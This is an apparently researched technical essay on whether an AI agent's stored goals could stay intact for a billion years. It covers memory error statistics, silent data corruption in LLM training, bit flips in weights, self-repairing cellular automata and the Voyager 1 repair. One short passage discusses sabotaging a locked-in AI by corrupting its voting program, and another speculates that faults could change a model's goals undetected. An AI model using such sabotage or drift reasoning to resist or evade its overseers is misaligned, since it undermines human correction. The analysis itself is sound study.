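Every probability so far assumes that the copies fail independently. A second calculation that goes beyond Finnveden's shows how strict this condition is. If an event that destroys or corrupts all the copies at once happens on average once every M years, the chance of avoiding it for a billion years is exp(−10⁹/M). For that chance to be at least 99%, M has to be at least about 100 billion years, or about seven times the age of the universe.

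Adding copies does not change this figure. If bits flip a thousand times more often than expected, two more copies of each bit are enough to compensate. But if a single event destroys all the copies once every ten billion years on average, instead of once every hundred billion, the risk of losing everything is nearly 10%, however many copies there are. The independence of the copies therefore matters much more than the flip rate.

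Finnveden assumes five sites that each fail once in a thousand days. Together they would suffer about 1.8 losses a year, or 1.8 billion in a billion years. To stay within the 1% limit, fewer than one in 180 billion of these losses could spread to all the sites.

Natural disasters alone might push the risk above the 1% target. Forethought cites an estimate of about one in 10,000 per century for the risk that a natural disaster ends humanity or permanently destroys civilisation. At that rate, about a thousand such disasters would occur in a billion years. Machines should survive most of them, because large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten humans mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, and a machine civilisation could run on nuclear power. But the risk would have to fall by a factor of 100,000 to meet the target. The Sun is also likely to make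 Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals in about a billion years. Sites around other stars would share fewer dangers, but news of a loss would take years to reach the other sites, while the calculation for five sites assumed replacement within a day.

Software is a more ordinary common cause. If every site runs the same voting program, a faulty update can make all of them overwrite good data with bad on the same day. Rosenthal (2010), in *Bit Preservation*, reports that operator error reputedly caused three-quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years. Using different hardware and software at each site reduces the shared risk, but costs much more than buying five identical systems. Moving the data to new machines every five years leaves the total time at risk unchanged and adds 200 million migrations over a billion years, each of which can go wrong.

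Sabotage is the hardest common cause to quantify. Formation Research, which looks for ways to prevent harmful lock-in, accepts Forethought's storage argument and suggests deliberately introducing errors into an AI that has locked in bad values. Random noise would do little to a memory with voting, because it would have to flip most copies of the same bit before the next reset. An attacker would do better to corrupt the voting program. Because such an attack is possible, Formation Research goes too far in concluding that the AI could keep control without error "in perpetuity".

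No test could show whether a real system meets Finnveden's target. Rosenthal considers a much easier goal, a 50% chance of keeping a petabyte intact for a century. If errors were independent, each bit would need a half-life (the time after which it has an even chance of having flipped) of 8 × 10¹⁷ years. On Finnveden's assumptions, three copies and a daily vote would have about an 80% chance of keeping the data intact for a century. Checking that a system meets Rosenthal's goal would mean filling a thousand such systems with data, waiting a year, and looking for a handful of flipped bits among 8 × 10¹⁸. Finnveden's target requires an error rate about 700 million times lower.

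## Hardware faults in the computers that run AI models

Finnveden estimates that five copies of each bit could keep a petabyte intact for a billion years. The estimate assumes that bits flip at a rate taken from IBM's cosmic-ray studies and that copies fail independently. Data-centre operators have logged enough memory errors to check both assumptions.

### Memory errors in data centres

*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) reports the first large field study of memory errors, covering most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. In an average year, about a third of the machines and just over 8% of the memory modules (small circuit boards that each carry several chips) had at least one error that the hardware corrected, and 1.3% of machines had one that it could not correct. The average rate was 25,000 to 75,000 errors per megabit per billion hours of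 operation, compared with 200 to 5,000 in earlier studies.

A small fraction of modules produced most of these errors. Among modules with any errors, the median was 42 to 167 errors a year, depending on the type of machine, but the mean was 20,000 to 140,000. The worst fifth of these modules accounted for over 94% of the total. A module with one error was 13 to 228 times as likely as an error-free module to have another in the same month. Cosmic rays strike at random and would be unlikely to hit the same module repeatedly, so Schroeder and colleagues concluded that most errors probably came from physical defects. Errors also became more common after only 10 to 18 months of use.

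An error is one wrong reading, and a fault is its cause. A memory cell stuck at 1 is a single fault, but it can produce an error every time the computer reads it. Sridharan and Liberty separated temporary from permanent faults in 11 months of records from a supercomputer. Its scrubber, a circuit that reads through memory and writes corrected values back, cleared errors with temporary causes, so an error that kept returning suggested damage. At least 70% of the faults were permanent. According to *Cerberus* (2026), as memory cells get smaller, wear and manufacturing variation increasingly outweigh passing disturbances as causes of errors, and errors tend to affect groups of up to 16 neighbouring bits.

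AI models mostly run on accelerators such as GPUs, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted close to the processor. For *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected two years of records from over 60,000 HBM stacks in 19 data centres. The hardware corrected 466 million errors, all in only 10,817 memory cells across 808 stacks.

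*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) compared uncorrectable errors in two generations of Nvidia GPU in an academic computing system. The rates work out to one error per GPU every 32 years of operation for the A100 and every ten years for the newer H100, which has more than twice as much memory. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have an error about every 53 minutes. These figures are rough because they come from only 34 errors on A100s and 24 on H100s.

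Most personal computers lack error-correcting memory. An engineer who works on the Firefox browser and posts as gabrielesvelto reported in 2026 that about 25,000 of the 470,000 crash reports in one week showed signs of a flipped bit. Often the machine had only one bad bit in its memory, which did no harm until the machine stored something important there.

### The billion-year calculation with measured rates

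Google's figures convert to between 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ flips per bit per day, or roughly 40 to 115 times Finnveden's assumed rate. Putting them into his formula gives the following expected losses from a petabyte over a billion years:

| Flips per bit per day | Bits lost with five copies | Bits lost with seven copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ (Finnveden) | 0.0001 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Google, low) | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
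| 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ (Google, high) | 150 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |

At the measured rate, more than five copies are needed, and seven are plenty. But the formula assumes that each error is a new bit flip in a random place, and the field data show that this is wrong.

Counting errors exaggerates the number of damaged bits, because one faulty cell can produce many errors. In the records of Wu and colleagues, the average was about 43,000 per faulty cell. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024) counted faults instead in *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field*, and found 72 per billion chip-hours for one manufacturer and 96 for another. About 77% of the faults affected a single bit. If the chips held eight gigabits each, a common size for that generation, the chance of a single-bit fault in any particular bit is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ a day. Even three copies would survive faults this rare if each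 bad cell were replaced within a day. Finnveden's scheme only resets cells to the majority value, which doesn't fix a stuck cell.

Faults that disable a whole chip are much rarer, at 0.4 to 0.7 per billion chip-hours, but each one causes the loss of billions of bits. Any particular bit is tens of millions of times more likely to be lost because its chip fails than because its own cell does, so the copies have to be on different chips. Suppose five chips hold identical data, and the data are lost if three of them are out of service at the same time. At 0.7 faults per billion chip-hours, the risk of losing any of the petabyte this way over a billion years is about 1 in 57,000 if someone replaces failed chips within a day. If replacement takes a month, the risk is 1.6%, which exceeds the 1% target.

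In Google's data, about 1.6% of modules produced 94% of the errors, so a bad module had roughly 59 times the average error rate. With all seven copies of each bit on one module, the risk of losing data at the high Google rate rises from less than one in a million to about 16%. Spreading copies over separate modules avoids this, but identical modules can still share weak spots. Wu and colleagues found more than four times as many faulty columns at four positions in the HBM chips as elsewhere, and they suspect electrical interference between neighbouring lines. Writing each copy to the same address on identical chips would put every copy of some bits in a weak column.

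### Silent data corruption

Error-correcting memory protects a value only after the processor has written it. If the processor adds two numbers incorrectly, the memory stores the wrong sum with valid check bits and reports no error. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

In 2021, Dixit and colleagues at Meta described a processor that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it got very similar calculations right. A program that used such results to calculate file sizes treated some files as empty, and their data went missing. The same year, Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few such faulty cores per several thousand machines. Meta later attributed 6 of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to the same problem, known as silent data corruption, but that count can include only the cases somebody noticed.

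According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), silent data corruption is usually caused by a hidden hardware defect that produces errors only under certain conditions or after long use. The study compared training on affected machines with training computed correctly. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, stayed similar, but the weights drifted from their correct values, and models trained on different machines converged to different solutions.

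Some corruption is easier to spot. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that corruption can cause sudden jumps in the training loss or produce "not a number" values, which spread through later calculations. It can also permanently change the weights.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected faults while training two small language models. When a model was processing text, lasting harm came mainly from faults in the query and key calculations, which determine how much each word draws on the words before it. When the training program was calculating adjustments to the weights, a fault's location mattered much less than the sizes of the numbers involved. Xia and colleagues then added protection where the harm was greatest by repeating the query and key calculations, checking for abnormal growth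 in the signal between layers, and rescaling the weight adjustments. With these protections, training stayed close to a fault-free run and took 1.65% to 6.76% longer. The largest model in either 2026 study had about 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have, so the detailed results may not apply to them.

### What a flipped bit does to a neural network

A trained network computes each output from a very large number of weights, so a small change in one weight usually makes little difference. How much a bit flip changes a weight depends on which bit flips. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the power of two), and seven give the mantissa (the digits).

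Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of a bfloat16 weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, and flipping the highest mantissa bit changes it to 0.75. Flipping the sign bit makes it −0.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is large enough to dominate every sum that includes it.

*RangeGuard* (2026) flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate results of an image classifier and two Llama language models. Flips in sign and mantissa bits did little harm until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong, but flips in exponent bits caused catastrophic failures at a rate of one in a trillion. The larger Llama model has about 130 billion weight bits, so at that rate most copies of its weights would contain no flipped bit. The failures must therefore come from occasional flips, and *RangeGuard* confirms that a single exponent flip can be enough to cause one.

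Some weights also matter far more than others. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested a small language model whose weights were 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. Each of 500 trials randomly flipped about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits, probably more than 100,000 flips. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. The researchers also tested flips one at a time and found single bits that could each cause such a collapse.

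Double flips are of interest because ordinary error-correcting memory repairs single ones. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) compared the two in the language model Phi. Average accuracy over 13 benchmarks was 63.97 after one flip in a random weight and 61.92 after two flips in the same weight. The small gap fits the general pattern, though the averages could include a few runs that failed completely.

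Designers can also build protection into the model. *SANAI* (2026) describes an error-correcting code whose check bits are stored inside the weights. The language models collapsed at every error rate tested without the code, but with it their perplexity stayed close to normal with up to 6% of bits wrong. Three models with 7 to 13 billion weights were essentially unaffected at 8%. These error rates are far higher than those of any functioning memory hardware.

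### Goals held in weights

An agent that keeps its goal as a sentence in a file has perhaps a few hundred bytes to protect. If the agent is built on a neural network, training has also spread goals, or at least dispositions, over billions of weights, and nobody can identify the bits that store them.

A random bit flip will usually leave a model's goals alone because it changes so little. A very damaging flip would probably ruin the model's language as well as its goals, so the failure would be easy to notice. A model that still wrote fluently but pursued slightly different goals would be much harder to catch. The flip experiments measured perplexity and benchmark accuracy, so they could easily have missed such a model.

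Faults during training seem the more likely way for hardware to change a goal unnoticed, because the weights can end up with different values while the loss looks normal. Two models with the same loss might still choose differently in situations that the training data rarely covered. This is conjecture, because the training studies did not compare the models' goals either.

Once training ends, the weights are an ordinary file that an operator can copy and check without knowing which bits matter. An eight-billion-weight model in BF16 is 16 gigabytes, so seven copies fit on a cheap disk. An agent that keeps learning is harder to protect because its weights are supposed to change, and an operator who compares them with an old copy cannot tell learning from damage.

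### Repairs in use and what each one misses

Most servers use a code that corrects one wrong bit in each word of memory and detects two, typically by adding 8 check bits to 64 data bits. It can't correct faults that affect several bits of a word. Beigi and colleagues calculated that about a quarter of the faults in their data would cause uncorrectable errors under this code. A stronger design called chipkill spreads each word over many chips so that the memory can survive the loss of one chip. Chipkill would have handled every single-chip fault in their data. At Google, machines with chipkill had three to eight times fewer uncorrectable errors.

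Newer DDR5 chips also correct some errors internally, but *Cerberus* warns that a significant share of errors begin in the shared circuits and wiring, which this correction does not cover. Better error-correcting codes need extra memory and power. Microsoft's Grunzke (2026) describes a design for its data centres that halves the overhead of error correction, and notes that even very rare faults add up to an unacceptable number of errors across so many machines.

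Scrubbing stops single-bit errors from accumulating until two of them fall in the same word. Google's scrubbers covered a gigabyte every 45 minutes, so a machine with 32 gigabytes would get a full pass each day, as often as Finnveden's vote. Scrubbing can't repair a stuck cell or correct a number that was already wrong when the processor stored it.

A checksum is a short number computed from a file or message, which a computer can recompute later to see whether anything has changed. GPUs use checksums on the links between them and resend any data that fail the check. On disks, a checksum can reveal damage but can't undo it without a second copy. A matching checksum shows only that the data haven't changed since the computer calculated it. If a bit flips in memory before then, the wrong version will pass later checks.

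Training programs save checkpoints, complete copies of the weights and other working data, so that a run can restart after a crash, which is a routine event. In the system that Cui and colleagues studied, nearly every GPU error outside two categories ended the job it affected, and one double-bit memory error put a machine out of service for 19 hours. Checkpoints protect well against faults that stop the machine, but less well against silent corruption, because the program keeps running and saves the damaged weights in its next checkpoint. If the operator has deleted the older checkpoints, no clean copy is left. Altenbernd and colleagues therefore check each weight update as it happens and repeat the latest training step if the update looks harmful. This greatly reduced the damage in tests on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, though the check would miss a corrupted update that looks normal.

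The last resort is to stop using the damaged part. GPUs have spare rows of memory and can replace a failing row with a spare at the next reset. This worked for all 34 uncorrectable errors on the A100s but failed for 8 of the 24 on the H100s, and Cui and colleagues concluded that the mechanism had not kept pace with the larger memory. When the spares run out, the whole GPU has to be replaced. A machine that nobody can reach to repair, such as the Voyager 1 spacecraft, has to work around the failed part.

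Replacing a part before it fails, while its data are still readable, would be safer, but failures are hard to predict. In Google's servers, 65% to 80% of uncorrectable errors followed a corrected error in the same module within the same month, but at most 2.3% of modules with a corrected error went on to have an uncorrectable one that month. Replacing every module that had a corrected error would therefore mean discarding more than 40 working modules for each failure avoided. In HBM, Wu and colleagues found no clear link between the rate of corrected errors and the uncorrectable errors that need immediate action, so they built a new prediction system that also used temperature, power readings and the location of past errors.

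## Cellular automata that repair themselves under constant noise

Most of the repairs described so far depend on something that escapes the damage, such as a scrubbing circuit or a technician who swaps failed drives. Von Neumann's voting circuits work even when every part is equally likely to fail, but they need wires between distant gates. Repair is more constrained in cellular automata, because every cell is identical and receives information only from nearby cells.

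### One bit on a grid of faulty cells

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a fixed number of states. At each time step, every cell applies the same rule to its own state and those of a few neighbours to get its new state. With noise, each cell has a small probability ε of taking a wrong state at each step, independently of all other cells and steps.

The simplest task for such a grid is to remember one bit. The cells start either all at 0 or all at 1, and the automaton has remembered the bit if the cells still reveal which it was after a long run. Pippenger and McCann (2007), in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates*, treat keeping this bit as the essential difficulty of fault-tolerant computing, since a rule that can do so can also protect a computation.

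In this model, a fault changes a cell's state but never the rule it follows, as the computer scientist Peter Gács points out in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*. The results therefore apply to an agent whose repair rule is built into its circuits, but not directly to one that keeps its repair program in a file.

### Toom's rule

Under Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority state among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The mathematician Andrei Toom proved in 1974 that the rule withstands noise. Others had simulated it in 1969, according to Lake and Ro's *Squeezing codes* (2025).

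Suppose the correct state is 0 and noise has produced a square island of 1s, three cells on a side. The cell at the north-east corner has 0s to its north and east, so it becomes 0. Every other cell in the island has a 1 to its north or east and stays 1. At the next tick, the cells just west and just south of the lost corner have 0s to their north and east, so they become 0 too. The island loses 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 cells in successive ticks and is gone after five. A square with L cells on a side loses one of its 2L − 1 diagonals per tick, so it disappears in 2L − 1 ticks.

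An island of any other shape fits inside a right-angled triangle with the right angle at the south-west. Each tick shortens the triangle's sides by one cell, as Gács (2023) explains in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, so every island shrinks at a steady speed. Noise slows the shrinking, but weak enough noise doesn't stop it, even when every fault turns a cell to 1.

By Toom's theorem, for any tolerance δ above zero, an infinite grid has a fault rate ε above zero at which the chance that a given cell is wrong never exceeds δ. This holds even if an adversary chooses the state of every cell that suffers a fault.

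The difficult part of the proof is that new faults keep landing on and around the shrinking islands. Gács (2012), in *Reliably computing cellular automata*, deals with this by sorting faults according to how crowded they are. Take a complete record of the faults and delete every small burst that lies far from any other. The faults that remain form rarer, larger clusters. Delete the clusters that lie far from other clusters, and keep going. The chance that any fault close to a given cell is still in the record at stage k is less than

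2ε × 2^(−1.5^k)

By the tenth stage this is below 10⁻¹⁷ times ε. At each scale, Toom's rule can erase one cluster before another of the same size appears nearby.

The proofs give very pessimistic limits on how much noise the rule can take. Simulations suggest that it works with fault rates up to about 6% per tick, far higher than the fault rate of any memory chip on sale.

### Why a symmetric vote does worse

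If each cell instead takes the majority of itself and its northern, southern, eastern and western neighbours, a square island of wrong cells of any size lasts forever without noise. Even a corner cell has two neighbours in the island, so three of the five cells polled are wrong and it stays wrong. Unbiased noise wears the square away, but in simulations this takes about n² ticks for a square of side n.

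Biased noise is much worse than unbiased noise. Under symmetric voting, a disc of wrong cells with radius r shrinks at a speed of about 1/r, because the edge of a large disc is nearly straight and a straight edge doesn't move. If the noise only produces 1s, it pushes the edge of a disc of 1s outwards at a speed of about ε, the fault rate per cell per tick. The disc therefore grows once its radius exceeds roughly 1/ε. With one fault per hundred cells per tick, this critical radius is about 100 cells, and on a large enough grid noise will eventually produce a disc that big. Bias is also the realistic case, since the charge in a DRAM cell always drifts the same way.

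In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) considered every rule in which all cells update together, each by a majority vote among cells in the 3 × 3 block around it. They found that such a rule keeps its stored bit under weak noise of any bias if and only if a half-turn about a grid point changes the pattern of voting cells. Toom's L-shaped pattern meets this condition, but the symmetric cross does not, because a half-turn leaves it unchanged.

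### Squeezing rules and learned rules

Methods other than lopsided voting also work. In Lake and Ro's main example of a squeezing code, two kinds of update alternate. On even ticks, each 0 turns the cells above and below it to 0. On odd ticks, each 1 turns the cells to its left and right to 1. A six-by-six island of 1s becomes eight wide and four high, then ten wide and two high, and then disappears. An island of 0s gets taller and narrower until it disappears too. The rule can make an error larger before removing it. For instance, a column of ten wrong 1s grows to 30 wrong cells before shrinking.

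There are 2⁵¹² two-state rules that take a 3 × 3 block as input, too many to search for more such rules by brute force. Pajouheshgar and colleagues instead trained small neural networks to act as the rule and erase large islands of errors under noise, then converted each network into an ordinary two-state rule. Out of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced memories that withstood noise, and none of these used a majority vote. One of them works only when there is noise. Without noise, small islands of wrong cells last forever, but a moderate amount of noise with the right bias breaks them up.

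They also tested damage to the rule itself, which is a table of 512 entries, one for each possible block. They changed entries at random and checked whether the altered rule could still shrink islands of both kinds. For three of the rules they studied, the chance of success fell below half only after about 50 or more changes. This is only mildly encouraging for an agent whose repair rule might decay, because every cell received the same altered table and the test left out noise.

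In the same experiments, unbiased noise replaces a cell's state with a random one, so only half of the replacements change the state. Under this noise, Toom's rule holds its bit until about 14% of updates are replacements. A five-cell vote that Pajouheshgar and colleagues describe holds its bit until about 26%, even though its cells update at random times. If all the noise pushes cells toward the same state, that vote tolerates only about 4%.

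Updating at random times matters because a very large grid can't rely on a perfect shared clock, which would itself need protection from noise. Lawrence Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's rule works without one, but one of Lake and Ro's four families of squeezing codes falls into disorder without a clock even when there is no noise. Lake and Ro had only simulations for the other three. Chakraborty and Lee (2026), in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*, proved that the squeezing rule described above keeps its bit when cells update at random times. They group cells and ticks into large blocks and show that, from one block of time to the next, the random updates clear errors at least as well as a clocked rule that erases every island. The exceptions are rare enough for Toom's theorem to cover. That squeezing rule fails in three dimensions, so they also designed one that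 works there.

### Why one dimension is harder

In a single row of cells, an island is a stretch with two ends. A 0 to the left of a 1 could mark the left end of an island of 1s or the right end of an island of 0s. The nearby cells don't show which, so a simple local rule can't push the boundary in the right direction. Majority voting leaves both ends where they are, and noise then moves them back and forth at random. An island eventually closes up, but the average time this takes is infinite, and many others appear in the meantime. In two dimensions, the island's shape removes the ambiguity, because every finite island has a north-eastern extremity where Toom's rule can start shrinking it.

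The positive rates conjecture stated that every noisy one-dimensional automaton eventually loses all information about its initial state. "Noisy" means that every possible change of a cell's state has a probability above zero. There was good evidence for the conjecture. Gray proved it for all two-state rules that use only nearest neighbours and in which changing inputs from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Physicists also knew that one-dimensional magnets in thermal equilibrium can't keep their direction of magnetisation. If the conjecture had been true, lengthening a row of unreliable cells would not have made its memory last significantly longer, whatever rule the cells followed.

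### Gács's automaton

Gács (1986) disproved the conjecture in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* by constructing a one-dimensional automaton that computes reliably even though every cell errs with a constant probability. He built on an outline that Georgii Kurdyumov published in 1978. Because one dimension lacks the geometry needed to correct errors, the design relies on how the cells are organised.

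Gács divides the row into colonies of neighbouring cells. Each colony behaves as a single large cell of a second automaton, and takes many ticks, called a work period, to carry out one step of it. Every cell stores its address within the colony and its age, meaning how far the work period has progressed, which together determine what it should do next. In a simplified version from Gács's 2012 lectures, a work period runs as follows:

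1. The colony decodes its stored information by taking a majority vote over three copies.
2. It collects the states of the neighbouring colonies.
3. It computes the next state of the large cell that it represents.
4. It encodes the result and puts it in a holding area, leaving the original information untouched.
5. It repeats steps 1 to 4 twice more, using a new holding area each time. Each cell then replaces its stored information with the majority of the three results, all in one tick.

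Idle ticks between the stages ensure that a short burst of faults can spoil only one of the three results.

A fault can also change an address or an age, and a cell with the wrong address performs the wrong task. A purge rule empties small groups of cells whose addresses and ages don't fit their neighbours', and a healing rule refills the gap by continuing the numbering from the cells beside it. Two slower rules clear the remains of a colony that can't heal and let a neighbouring colony grow a new one in its place.

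These rules fail when a burst destroys whole colonies, because the stored information is gone. The second automaton handles this case by organizing its large cells into colonies too, which simulate still larger cells, and so on without limit. A destroyed colony is a single faulty cell at the level above, and the vote there corrects it. A fault appears at the second level only if at least two separate bursts hit the same area of the first, so a fault rate of ε becomes roughly ε² at the second level and ε⁴ at the third. Ignoring constant factors, a rate of one in a million falls to 10⁻¹² and then to 10⁻²⁴.

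Damage is hardest to deal with when it looks healthy. Suppose a burst erases two adjacent colonies and leaves one complete colony in the middle of the gap, half a colony's width out of place. Its cells are consistent with one another, so no local check finds anything wrong. Gács compares this to viruses and cancer. He solves it by letting the misplaced colony keep working. The large cell it simulates also has a purge rule, which applies because that cell doesn't fit with its neighbours. By carrying out this rule, the colony removes itself.

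The repair program also needs protection, because noise could corrupt a written copy kept in each colony. Gács therefore puts the text of the rules into the transition function. At set moments in each work period, every cell writes one bit of the text into its workspace, which gives the colony a fresh copy even if the last one was corrupted. This works at the bottom level because the model assumes that faults never alter the transition function.

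Gács's automaton is enormously complex. Each cell has a very large number of states, compared with two under Toom's rule. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) reports that very few people have managed to simulate the automaton on a computer, and presents a partial simulation of Gray's version. Lake and Ro describe even a numerical implementation of the full automaton as prohibitively difficult. Gács's result settles what is possible in principle, but nobody could build an agent's memory from it today. Finding a simpler example is still an open problem.

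Researchers have also applied the idea of self-repairing cellular automata to quantum memories. *Local decoder for the toric code via signal exchange* (2026) notes that a direct quantum version of Toom's rule needs a four-dimensional grid. *Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (2026) needs only a two-dimensional grid because it uses Gács's hierarchy of simulations.

### Every finite grid forgets

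Toom's and Gács's theorems guarantee an unlimited lifetime only on an infinite grid. On a finite grid, the bit is always lost eventually. If the grid has N cells and noise can flip any of them with probability ε, then at every tick there is a chance of at least ε^N that all the cells become 0, whatever they held before. This erases every trace of the starting state. The chance of avoiding it for t ticks is at most (1 − ε^N)^t, which goes to zero as t grows.

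For a grid of ten by ten cells and a fault rate of 1%, the probability ε^N that every cell fails at once is 10⁻²⁰⁰. In practice, far fewer errors can cause damage that Toom's rule doesn't repair. On an L × L grid whose opposite edges join up, a complete row of wrong cells has no corner, so the rule leaves it unchanged. Such a row needs only L errors instead of L².

Even so, a finite grid can keep its bit for a very long time. Under weak noise, an L × L grid following Toom's rule keeps it for more than 2^(cL) ticks, where c is a constant that depends on the noise. Lengthening each side by 1/c cells doubles this guaranteed lifetime. The guarantee is somewhat weaker for one-dimensional rows. When a row of N cells following Gács's rule stores information along its whole length, the lifetime he guarantees grows faster than any power of N but more slowly than an exponential.

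The same trade-off applies to computing. Gács and Reif (1988) replaced each cell of an arbitrary one-dimensional automaton with a flat sheet of copies and stacked the sheets side by side into a three-dimensional block. At every tick, the cells first apply Toom's rule within their sheet and then the original automaton's rule across the sheets. For a computation on S cells lasting T ticks, the width of each sheet only has to grow with the logarithm of S × T. Squaring S × T therefore doubles the width and quadruples the number of copies of each cell.

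### Reversible rules forget almost at once

Taati's theorem also shows how fast noise erases information under reversible rules, which can run backwards. A region n cells across becomes indistinguishable from pure noise after a number of ticks proportional to log n.

The argument is easiest to follow for a finite memory of N one-bit cells. Its entropy can be at most N bits, which is the value for pure noise. Let D be the amount by which the actual entropy falls short of N. A memory whose contents are completely certain has D = N, and a memory that has lost everything has D = 0. A reversible rule never merges two different contents into one, so it leaves D unchanged. Noise reduces it. Flipping a cell with probability ε has the same effect as replacing it with the result of a coin toss with probability 2ε, and so after t ticks

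D ≤ (1 − 2ε)^t × N

With a fault rate of 1%, the shortfall in a megabyte of memory drops below a hundredth of a bit after about 1,000 ticks. A petabyte takes about 2,000 ticks, so a billion times as much memory lasts only about twice as long. Under Toom's rule, the lifetime instead grows exponentially with the width of the grid.

On an infinite grid, a reversible rule could in principle carry entropy out of a region across its edges. Taati showed that this can't remove entropy as fast as noise adds it, because noise acts on every cell in the region while entropy leaves only through the border. Information also spreads by no more than a fixed number of cells per tick, so a large input would be gone before any cell could process it.

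An apparent exception is a result by Dorit Aharonov and colleagues, described by Taati, in which a reversible circuit computes reliably under noise. To run for d steps, the circuit starts with 3^d copies of every input bit and combines the copies in threes at each step. Twenty steps would need about 3.5 billion copies of each bit. The circuit uses up the clean copies as it moves its errors into them. The theorem also assumes that noise strikes every cell at every tick, and Taati leaves open whether a reversible machine that handles only a little data at a time could do better.

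Toom's rule avoids this because it is irreversible. When it removes a single wrong cell, the grid becomes the same as if the error had never happened, so it keeps no record of the error. By Landauer's argument, that information leaves as heat. Noise at a rate of 1% adds about 0.08 bits of entropy per cell to a clean grid at each tick, and to stay clean the grid must release at least the corresponding heat for as long as it runs. No one yet knows how irreversible a rule must be to withstand a given level of noise.

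A memory that repairs itself indefinitely needs irreversible steps, a supply of energy to drive them, and somewhere to send the entropy. It also needs more cells to last longer, which would eventually become impossible in a universe that allows only finite size. A similar dependence on energy-driven steps appears at the molecular scale. *Nonequilibrium protein complexes as molecular automata* (2025) models rings of proteins in which enzymes switch each unit according to its neighbours. For one such rule, the time a ring takes to lose its memory grows exponentially with the number of units. But when units switch spontaneously about as often as the enzymes switch them, error correction breaks down.

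### Heat and broken cells

Every cell in Gács and Reif's three-dimensional block produces heat, which can leave only through the surface. Doubling the length of each side multiplies the heat by eight but the surface by only four, so beyond some size the block overheats. Gács concludes that automata of this kind cannot be arbitrarily large. A flat grid has no such limit, because each cell can release its heat into the space above it.

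Flat grids have a different weakness, which is permanent faults. All the theorems above assume that a faulty cell works normally again at the next tick, but most of the memory faults in Sridharan and Liberty's supercomputer records were permanent. Pippenger and McCann report McCann's proof that Toom's rule fails if any fraction of the cells, however small, is permanently broken and behaves in the worst possible way. The same is true of every two-state rule on a flat grid in which extra 1s in the input never turn an output from 1 to 0. A three-dimensional version of Toom's rule tolerates broken cells but runs into the problem of heat. A flat memory that relies on simple voting would therefore need a way to find and replace its broken cells.

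## Voyager 1: repairing a memory that cannot be replaced

In November 2023, part of the memory on the Voyager 1 spacecraft failed permanently. Most of the theorems about cellular automata leave out permanent faults like this one. NASA launched Voyager 1 in 1977 to fly past Jupiter and Saturn, and it is now farther from Earth than any other human-made object. Nobody can bring it a new part, so engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) repaired it by radio.

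### An unreadable signal

One of Voyager 1's computers, the flight data subsystem (FDS), packages the spacecraft's data for transmission. Separate computers handle commands and keep its antenna pointed at Earth. On 14 November 2023 the spacecraft stopped sending readable data, although its radio signal still arrived. NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* reported that the spacecraft was still carrying out commands, but that the FDS was not communicating properly with the unit that prepares data for the transmitter.

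On 1 March 2024, the engineers sent a command they called a "poke". According to NASA's March account, *Interstellar Mission Update NASA Makes Progress Toward Understanding Voyager 1 Issue* (2024), the command was meant to make the FDS try different sequences in its software, in case one of them bypassed the damage. Radio signals took 22.5 hours each way. The reply on 3 March contained a section that differed from the rest of the unreadable stream. An engineer who worked on NASA's network of antennas decoded it and found that it was a readout of the whole FDS memory. NASA's April account, *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution*, describes the readout as the purpose of the command, but the March account suggests that luck played some part.

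The readout showed that about 3% of the memory was corrupted. The engineers suspected a single chip, which might have been hit by an energetic particle or worn out after 46 years.

### How one chip spoiled 256 words

EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* gives enough detail to reconstruct the damage. The FDS memory holds 8,192 words of 16 bits each, spread over 512 chips that store 256 bits each. Each chip supplies one bit to each of 256 words. The failed chip therefore held 1/512 of the bits but corrupted one word in 32, or about 3%, as NASA measured.

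An error-correcting code could have corrected the errors, because each damaged word had only one bad bit. A Hamming code needs five check bits to protect 16 data bits, so it would have added 160 chips to the memory's 512. Voyager's designers instead included a complete second FDS, which also protected against faults outside the memory. The second computer's memory failed in October 1981, according to EEJournal, and the first then ran without a backup for 42 years.

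The chip that failed in 2023 may have failed at random. RCA, which made the chips, reported that two of the 10,346 it supplied for Voyager 1 and its twin, Voyager 2, failed in their first 52 months in space. That is about five failures per billion chip-hours. At that rate, a memory of 512 chips would lose one every 44 years on average. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two failures, but it is consistent with a random failure after 46 years.

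### Moving the code

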